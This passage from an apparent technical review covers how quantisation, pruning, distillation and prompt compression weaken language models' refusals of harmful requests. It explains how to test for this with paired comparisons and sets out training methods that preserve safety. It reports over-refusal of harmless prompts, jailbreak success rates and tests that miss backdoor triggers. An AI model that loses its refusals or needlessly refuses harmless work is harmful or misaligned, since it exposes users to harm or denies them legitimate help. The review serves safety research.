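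The figures also depend on how the study counted refusals. Kadadekar used both phrase matching and a judge model, and the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one version. Measured by the judge model, refusal changed by at most 57 points under AWQ, 51 under GPTQ and 8 under 3-bit GGUF. The table's larger numbers therefore seem to come from phrase matching, and the 3-bit version would not qualify under the judge model's count. The biggest losses are too large to be explained by the counting method alone.

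Kadadekar also correlated quality scores with safety scores within each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, the correlations across six models would differ in sign 31 times out of 32, so the result is consistent with no relationship. That is reason enough not to use quality as a substitute for a safety test.

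Checking the model's internals did not detect the loss either, because the direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.97) in every quantised version examined, including those that had stopped refusing. More variety in how refusals opened was a better warning sign. An index based on such changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and cleared 23 other versions. However, Kadadekar set the index's thresholds on the same data, and calculating the index requires running harmful prompts anyway.

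### Pruning, quantisation and distillation compared

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared all three kinds of compression on more than 40 datasets. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that each compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept. A figure above 100% means the score improved.

| Method | Llama, knowledge | Llama, safety | Qwen, knowledge | Qwen, safety |
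|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 83.7% | 100.7% | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 85.5% | 100.9% | 93.4% | 78.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9% | 84.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2% | 101.9% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 92.3% | 86.4% | – | – |
| Minitron-Width, distilled | 95.1% | 84.2% | – | – |
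| Low-Rank Clone, distilled | – | – | 91.9% | 71.9% |

SmoothQuant and AWQ reduced safety very little, while GPTQ and distillation reduced it somewhat in both models. Pruning reduced the safety score only in Qwen. The distilled models had also lost about half their weights before or during distillation, so imitation alone may not have caused their drop in safety.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and method and found a rank correlation of −0.04 between safety and retained performance. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics had correlations with performance of 0.73 to 0.90. With only 17 data points, the safety result rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

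Many of the damaged models would have failed a broader set of ordinary tests. The distilled Llamas, for example, lost more than half of their ability to follow instructions. The clearest hidden loss was in Qwen quantized with GPTQ, which kept 99% of its knowledge and reasoning while its resistance to jailbreaks fell from 87.0% to 59.5%.

An average safety score can also hide a loss. Minitron-Depth refused 36.0% of requests for help with misuse, compared with 87.0% for the original Llama, but its safety score fell by only 14% because the average also includes resistance to jailbreaks, which barely changed, and the handling of harmless prompts that look dangerous, which improved. A model that refuses less of everything will tend to do better on these harmless prompts.

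Individual results from *UNICOMP* should be read with caution. Three of the six safety scores for the two original models are 86.97%, and other values recur in unrelated places, possibly because of a copying error. The classifier that judged jailbreaks agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 examples.

### Rare failures and paired tests

Even a test made entirely of harmful requests can miss a rare failure. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent requests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a perfect score on 300 prompts shows only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. These figures assume independent prompts, so 100 requests in 30 wordings each give a much weaker bound than 3,000 separate requests.

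To compare two models, it helps to give both the same prompts and look only at those where the outcomes differ. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapt a 1947 test for this purpose in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If compression has not changed the overall refusal rate, each of these outcomes is equally likely to have changed in either direction. For example, the pruned Llama-3.2-1B stopped refusing 14 prompts and started refusing 10 others. A fair coin would give at least 14 heads in 24 tosses 27% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a decline.

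For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, their analysis implies that the number of prompts needed is about

N = (1.645 + 0.842)²·f/d²

where f is the share of prompts that flip and d is the change in the failure rate. Suppose compression makes a model stop refusing 7% of harmful prompts and start refusing another 2%, so that its refusal rate falls from 90% to 85%. Detecting this takes about 220 prompts. Treating the two models as separate samples would take about 540 prompts for each.

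Suppose the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which means 4,000 more harmful answers a day if the model receives a million harmful requests daily. If the cheaper model repeats all of the original's failures and adds new ones, f is 0.4% and the formula gives about 1,550 prompts. If the two models fail on entirely different prompts, f is 0.6% and the formula gives 2,300. The formula is rough when there are so few flips, and an exact calculation gives about 1,700 and 2,500 for the two cases.

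Several of the pruning and distillation experiments used 100 harmful requests. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would have a 61% chance of a perfect score on a test that small. Those experiments could detect a large drop in refusals, but not a fivefold rise in a rare failure.

A small test rarely finds a significant difference, so finding none is not evidence that two models are equally safe. Singh proposes that developers state in advance how large a difference they would accept, then test whether the true difference is smaller. The same formula gives the number of prompts needed for this test if d is the accepted margin and the models are truly equal. With 9% of prompts flipping and a margin of 2 points, about 1,400 prompts are needed. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original in accuracy and found that no margin had been stated in advance for any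 of them.

### Errors in measuring refusal

Compression can also make a model look safer than it is, because a test that counts only harmful answers shows an improvement when nonsense replaces them. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* avoids this problem by sorting replies into three groups. The table shows the results for LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that accepts both images and text.

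| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

At 50% pruning, genuine refusals had fallen by almost half. Among coherent replies alone, the share of refusals fell from 39% to 28%, so the model had become less inclined to refuse as well as less capable.

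A model's weak language skills can have a similar effect. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model avoided answering because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. The same request in English might have produced a harmful answer.

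Judges can also make the opposite mistake and rate harmless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard rated many of those replies unsafe. Conclusions about safety also changed with the choice of judge and test prompts. Sometimes a judge gives no rating at all. In a trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked.

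When real failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them. A person can find the false alarms by checking the flagged replies, but this check won't reveal harmful replies that the judge missed.

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, studied a different efficiency technique, in which an encoder condenses a long prompt into a few vectors before the model reads it. Developers train the encoder to preserve the prompt's meaning but don't reward it for preserving refusal. The table shows how often four models refused harmful requests before and after prompt compression.

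| Model | Researchers' own prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% |

This resembles the conflict that critics of efficiency objectives describe, because the encoder did what its training rewarded and refusals still fell. But the judge could only mark each reply as a refusal or not, so an incoherent reply would count as a lost refusal. The published examples are coherent and plainly harmful, so some of the loss is real, but they don't show how much. The researchers compared answer quality only between compressed versions, never with the original. They also compressed the user's whole request, whereas most systems compress only the documents that come with it.

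### A test protocol and its gaps

A careful comparison of a model with its cheaper version could go as follows:

1. Choose the prompts and the acceptable margin in advance. Include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.
2. Run both models on every prompt with the same formatting and settings.
3. Run the original a second time with a different batch size. Rounding errors can flip answers even when nothing has changed, as Kübler and colleagues point out, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) uses such reruns to measure this background noise.
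4. Sort replies into genuine refusals, safe help, harmful answers and incoherent text, without telling the judge which model wrote them. Use a second judge, and have people check the disagreements.
5. Report flips in both directions, and apply the paired test.
6. Repeat the compression or training with different random choices. Singh found that changing only the sample of calibration text reversed the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ in 5 of 8 comparisons.

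Comparing a model's refusals with those of the original model would show whether refusal changed, but not whether the efficiency loss caused the change. Testing the cause requires a comparison with a copy trained on the same data without the efficiency loss.

Refusal is also only one kind of rarely triggered safety behaviour. After SparseGPT pruning, Llama kept its overall safety score in *UNICOMP*, but its score on one test of privacy awareness fell from 65.4% to 31.8%. A set of single harmful prompts would miss this drop, as well as harm that builds up over a long conversation or appears only when the model uses software tools. Fixed prompts also understate what an attacker could do by designing jailbreaks for the more efficient model. Adding more prompts of the same kind will not reveal a backdoor if none contains its trigger.

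## Ways to train for efficiency and safety together

Testing can show that a more efficient model refuses less often, but it does not restore the refusals. To preserve them, developers can include safety in the training objective alongside the efficiency loss. Most experiments on such methods study conflicts between safety and usefulness, or between safety and harmful examples in the training data. Applying the same methods to conflicts with an efficiency loss is a plausible extension, but researchers have hardly tested it.

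### Weighted sums

The simplest method adds safety as one more term:

L = L_main + a·L_eff + b·L_safe

L_eff is the efficiency loss, and L_safe is the prediction loss on a separate set of harmful requests with suitable replies. The method adds little computation beyond processing the extra examples, but it requires someone to choose the coefficients.

A developer who chooses them by average loss can easily neglect refusal. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 validation tokens belongs to a refusal, that there is no safety loss, and that the developer compares two values of a:

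| Coefficient a | Loss on ordinary tokens | Loss on refusal tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.000 | 1.0 | 1.999 |
| 0.01 | 1.998 | 2.0 | 1.998 |

The larger coefficient gives the lower average but cuts the typical probability of a refusal token from 37% to 14%. Adding a safety loss with b = 0.01 would make refusals count about eleven times as much in training. Training can then neglect, in the same way, any kind of request that makes up only a small share of the safety data.

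Lowering *a* weakens the helpful parts of the efficiency gradient along with the harmful ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *GIFT*, which combined a distillation loss with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They checked at each token whether the distillation gradient opposed the reinforcement-learning gradient. As training went on, they applied distillation to fewer tokens, dropping the most conflicting ones first and keeping the rest at full weight. This beat strong alternatives by up to 9.5% in relative terms on difficult maths problems. The distillation loss was used to speed up learning, not to shrink the model, but it is the nearest case to an efficiency loss. The check would miss conflicts with refusal unless the tasks rewarded refusal. For load balancing, a developer can use a bias instead of a loss, which removes the need to choose *a*.

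### Constraints and multipliers

A developer can set a limit on the safety loss instead of choosing b. Training then minimises the other losses subject to L_safe ≤ ε. The usual way to enforce the limit is to replace b with a multiplier λ that changes after every step:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ·(L_safe − ε))

Suppose the limit is 1.05 and efficiency training has pushed the safety loss to 1.25. If ρ is 0.1, λ rises by 0.02 per step and reaches 1 after 50 steps, unless the loss falls sooner. Once the loss is below the limit, λ shrinks and the efficiency loss has more influence on training.

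The protection therefore arrives late, and the delay depends on ρ. In *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which sets a limit for each training example, cutting ρ from 1 to 0.001 lowered the standard method's score on a ranking measure from 0.711 to 0.488. An "augmented" version, which also penalises violations directly, scored between 0.724 and 0.743 for values of ρ from 0.001 to 0.1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the guarantee behind multiplier methods holds only on average and not for the final model. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies whenever the model exceeds the limit.

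A limit on the average safety loss can also miss rare failures. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a model can meet such a limit while its loss rises sharply on a fixed share of examples. Suppose the loss rises by 4 on 20 of 1,000 safety examples and stays the same on the rest. The average rises by only 0.08, but the model becomes about 55 times less likely to give the desired reply to each of those 20 requests.

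Entesari and Fazlyab want to limit the share of examples whose loss has risen by more than a threshold τ. Counting examples gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with an upper bound that does:

average of max(0, 1 + β·(Δ − τ)) ≤ α

Δ is the rise in an example's loss since fine-tuning began, and α is the share of failures allowed. The main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values, the expression inside the average simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), so the rule limits the average rise to 0.005, and improvements on some examples don't offset rises on others. That is strict enough to rule out the 20 failures above. But because the limit applies to the average, the loss on one example in 1,000 could still rise by 5 without breaking it.

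One method takes the ordinary training step if that step stays within a constraint's limit. Otherwise, it subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient to keep the step within the limit. Computing that gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

### Replay

Replay mixes safety examples into the data for the efficiency stage. If they make up a share r of each batch, the loss is

L = (1 − r)·L_stage + r·L_safe

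so r does the work of a coefficient. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 finding that a share of about 5% is often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. In distillation, replay means adding harmful requests to the transfer set along with a safe teacher's replies. In pruning without further training, the calibration data play a similar part.

Safe behaviour on rare kinds of request still gets little protection. If 1% of a 500-sequence batch is safety data, each batch has five safety examples. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000 safety examples will appear once every 200 batches on average. Between appearances, only training on similar harmful requests protects the model's safe behaviour on it.

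Adding more safety examples does not reliably solve the problem. In *DataRx* (2026), which fine-tunes three chat models on primary-school maths, a larger share of safety data generally made the models safer but also increased over-refusal. The effect also depended on the data's source. A few examples from the Aegis collection sharply reduced the attack success rate, whereas adding more from BeaverTails made the models less safe. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports diminishing returns and rising over-refusal, and finds that a small, carefully selected sample gives a better balance.

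### Gradient projection

Projection handles conflicts between safety and efficiency gradients at each training step. For example, a model with two weights might have a safety gradient s = (2, 1) and an efficiency gradient e = (−6, 2).

1. Compute the dot product: (−6)·2 + 2·1 = −10. It is negative, so the gradients conflict. If it were zero or positive, e would stay as it is.
2. Divide by the squared length of s, which is 2² + 1² = 5. The result is −2.
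3. Subtract that multiple of s from e: (−6, 2) + 2·(2, 1) = (−2, 4). The dot product with s is now zero.
4. Add s, which gives (0, 5), and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.01, the second weight falls by 0.05 and the first doesn't move.

| Combined gradient | Change in safety loss | Change in efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−4, 3) | +0.05 | −0.30 |
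| With projection, (0, 5) | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The safety loss now falls instead of rising, but the efficiency loss falls only a third as fast.

The original method, by Yu and colleagues, uses projection to remove the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other. A developer who puts safety first can leave the safety gradient alone and change only the efficiency gradient. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied this one-sided version in image classifiers. They proved that the loss whose gradient is left alone falls at each step if the step is small enough.

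In practice, the protected gradient is only an estimate from one batch. If the batch contains two refusals, the estimate may be a poor guide to refusal in general. Chen and Shao's team reduce the noise by keeping a short record of recent gradients and removing whatever opposes them, but the record can't contain a direction that never came up in the safety data. Adam, a common optimiser, can also reintroduce the conflict because it rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. If it rescaled (−2, 4) to (−1, 1), the dot product with s would be −1, so the step would again oppose s.

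Gradients that don't conflict on average may still need projection, because they can conflict at many individual steps. In the video experiment in *AcrossVAM2.0*, the average cosine was near zero, but the gradients conflicted in about half of the late training steps. Two unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time, though only very slightly, so a developer needs to look at the size of the negative cosines as well as their number. Projection preserved sharpness more reliably in that experiment, with pictures at least as sharp as the control's in all three runs, compared with two of the three runs without it. However, the error in tracking motion, which the auxiliary loss targeted, fell slightly less with projection (0.0071) than without it (0.0085).

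Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied projection to safety training. They protected general ability from the safety gradient, so the roles are the reverse of those in the worked example. Every few steps they computed reference gradients on small samples of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They then removed the part of the safety gradient g that lay along either of them:

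g̃ = g − U·(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the reference gradients. This removes helpful overlap as well as conflict. The table shows results after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. The first two scores measure safety, and the others measure how well the model follows explicit instructions and answers short factual questions.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | Instructions | Short facts |
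|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |

Projection preserved much of the models' ability to follow instructions, though Llama lost some safety as a result. The paper's headline figure, an average of relative gains over ten tests, is less informative. For Qwen it rose from 34.0% to 42.7%, but 7.5 points of that rise came from the short factual questions, of which the model never answered more than 3.5% correctly.

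The method mainly protected what the reference gradients covered. In preference training alone, Qwen scored 1.6% on short facts without projection, 1.9% with a helpfulness reference and 3.2% with a truthfulness reference. To protect refusals from an efficiency loss, developers would take the reference gradients from refusal examples and project the efficiency gradient. But a reference built from requests about poisons might do little to protect refusals of malware requests.

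### Conflict in particular attention heads

Projection usually treats the model as one long list of weights. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict in individual attention heads and gave each head a score before safety training began:

C = ½·(1 − cos)·e^(u − r)

Here cos is the cosine between the head's gradients for safety and for general ability. To get u and r, the researchers switched off each head in turn and ranked the heads from 0 to 1 by how much general ability (u) and refusal (r) changed. A head with a cosine of −0.5, a u of 0.9 and an r of 0.2 scores 1.51. A head with a cosine of 0.2, a u of 0.3 and an r of 0.8 scores 0.24, and this lower score makes it a better place to teach refusal.

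They then gave three models the same safety training but let it change only some of the heads. The table shows average scores for two of the models.

| Heads trained | Llama, general | Llama, safety | Qwen, general | Qwen, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
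| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 |

Choosing the right heads clearly helped Qwen. For Llama, training the high-conflict heads was hardly worse than training random ones, so much of the benefit came from training fewer heads. Projection could partly replace head selection, since training all of Qwen's heads with it gave scores of 74.1 for general ability and 77.0 for safety. Cai and colleagues observed that training every head without projection made the models reject harmless prompts.

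A developer could adapt this to an efficiency loss by scoring each head on how much its efficiency and refusal gradients conflict, then freezing the highest-scoring heads. The map would need to cover more of the model, because Cai and colleagues examined only one set of weights in each head, and load balancing and expert pruning mostly concern other parts. RASA, MESA and SEAL already make comparable choices among experts. A map drawn before training could also go out of date, and it doesn't cover kinds of request missing from the sample used to draw it.

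### Alternating updates

Instead of combining the gradients, a developer can alternate between phases of training on the efficiency objective and on safety. SafeMoE does this with its drift penalty. The method takes little compute and is easy to add to existing software, but refusal can decline throughout each efficiency phase. If 100 efficiency steps each raise the safety loss by 0.002, ten safety steps must each lower it by 0.02 to undo the increase. Behaviours that the safety phase doesn't cover don't recover this way, and the developer has to end training after a safety phase.

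Entesari and Fazlyab compared their constraint with Lisa and SafeGrad. Lisa alternates between the two kinds of training and pulls the weights back towards the safety-trained model, and SafeGrad uses projection. The researchers fine-tuned each model on primary-school maths mixed with an equal number of harmful examples. The table shows each model's share of harmful replies and its accuracy in maths.

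| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B, harmful | Maths | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% | 78.6% | 17.5% |
| No protection | 63.7% | 63.3% | 89.4% | 35.5% |
| Alternating (Lisa) | 53.2% | 29.0% | 84.8% | 42.7% |
| Projection (SafeGrad) | 49.5% | 54.2% | 82.4% | 35.8% |
| Constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harmful replies at their starting level but reduced maths accuracy the most, while projection's results fell in between. An efficiency loss on harmless data should work against safety much less than thousands of repetitions of harmful examples, so the trade-off could be milder with such a loss.

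### The order of training stages

Developers often compress a model first and align it afterwards, because aligning a small model takes less compute and the final stage can repair damage from compression. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. They say that distillation tends to drop rare behaviour, which is hard to recover through later alignment.

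Their argument depends on the penalty that most preference training includes for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood at the start. Suppose a refusal receives a reward of 1, any other reply receives 0, and the penalty has strength β. Training can then multiply the reference model's odds of refusing by at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A model that starts with a 1% chance of refusing can reach 99.6%, but one that starts with a one-in-a-million chance can reach only 2.2%. In reinforcement learning, the second model would also almost never produce a refusal to reward. Training on written pairs of replies avoids that last problem because the pairs supply the refusals.

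Cha and Cho compared aligning a model before distillation with aligning it afterwards. They first used simple two-dimensional distributions with eight clusters, one of which was the target. Aligning first gave higher rewards and steadier results over 20 runs. They found the same with small language models, where they either aligned a 360-million-parameter model and then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter one, or distilled first and then aligned the 135-million-parameter model.

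The experiment with language models provides little evidence about refusal. Aligning first meant aligning a model nearly three times as large, so size may explain part of the advantage. The target behaviour was writing text to which a third model assigned high probability. That model was trained on unusually predictable samples, so the target behaviour was hardly rare. Aligning first also depends on a transfer set that includes requests the teacher refuses.

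Pruning experiments give some support to aligning last. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed whole attention heads and neurons from Llama-3.1-8B. With 30% removed, its score for following explicit instructions fell from 74% to 41%, while knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually. After pruning a smaller Llama, they found that training it on everyday instructions restored more than training it on maths problems, although the average gains were only 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points. They also compared pruning before and after distillation, and pruning first scored higher in 31 of 45 comparisons, by an average of 0.9 points. They did not measure refusal, but the results suggest the order of stages may matter less than whether the last one trains the behaviour the developer wants to keep. A narrow correction such as SafeSteer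 could serve as that last stage, provided the compressed model still has a refusal direction to strengthen.

Some methods improve efficiency and safety together. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety while storing a fine-tuned model's weights in 8 bits, and reports lower harmfulness with similar task accuracy. Patel and colleagues obtained more refusals than ordinary pruning did for the same amount of computation per token. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switched off safety neurons during safety training. The choice of neurons mattered, because in control runs attacks succeeded 50% of the time when they switched off random neurons, close to the 52% when they switched off none. Pruning that ignores safety would therefore probably not push refusal into other neurons the way switching off safety neurons does.

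No experiment here compares how aligning first, compressing first and doing both together affect refusal in the same model. Researchers could adapt Cha and Cho's design by making refusal the target and keeping the aligned model the same size in both orders.

### Safety data, over-refusal and cost

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they protect only the behaviour that their safety data represent. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, Llama gave harmful replies to 55.3% of test prompts before any of their training. Training it on 5,000 supposedly safe replies from BeaverTails raised that to 78.6%, and the constraint then kept it there. *DataRx* also had trouble with BeaverTails. Good safety data that contain only plain requests in English may still not protect refusals of jailbreaks, requests in other languages or harmful tasks that use software tools. One way to check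 is to leave some kinds of harmful request out of the safety data and test the model on them afterwards.

Over-refusal can increase because harmful training requests contain harmless phrases, which the model learns to associate with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts those phrases and uses them as harmless training examples, which gave a better balance than adding everyday instructions from Alpaca. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on safe replies that only explained why a request was a problem, without stating a refusal, refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on refusal statements. This held for safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

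A developer can also give over-refusal its own limit and multiplier. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) does this while training an adjustment to a model's internal activity. At first, strengthening refusal made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The multiplier rose until it had corrected this, which took about 150 steps.

Protection also takes computation. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and replaying 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes. Cai and colleagues' method takes about a minute to score each attention head, or some 17 hours for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on one processor. Computing the protected gradients less often saves time but weakens the protection. When Sun and colleagues never refreshed their reference gradients, Qwen's score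 for short facts was no better than without projection. Doubling the computation for a short fine-tuning stage may be worthwhile, since the developer runs it once and saves computation on every later reply. Doubling it would be much harder to justify in pre-training, where the load-balancing loss has most of its effect and the model has not yet learned to refuse.
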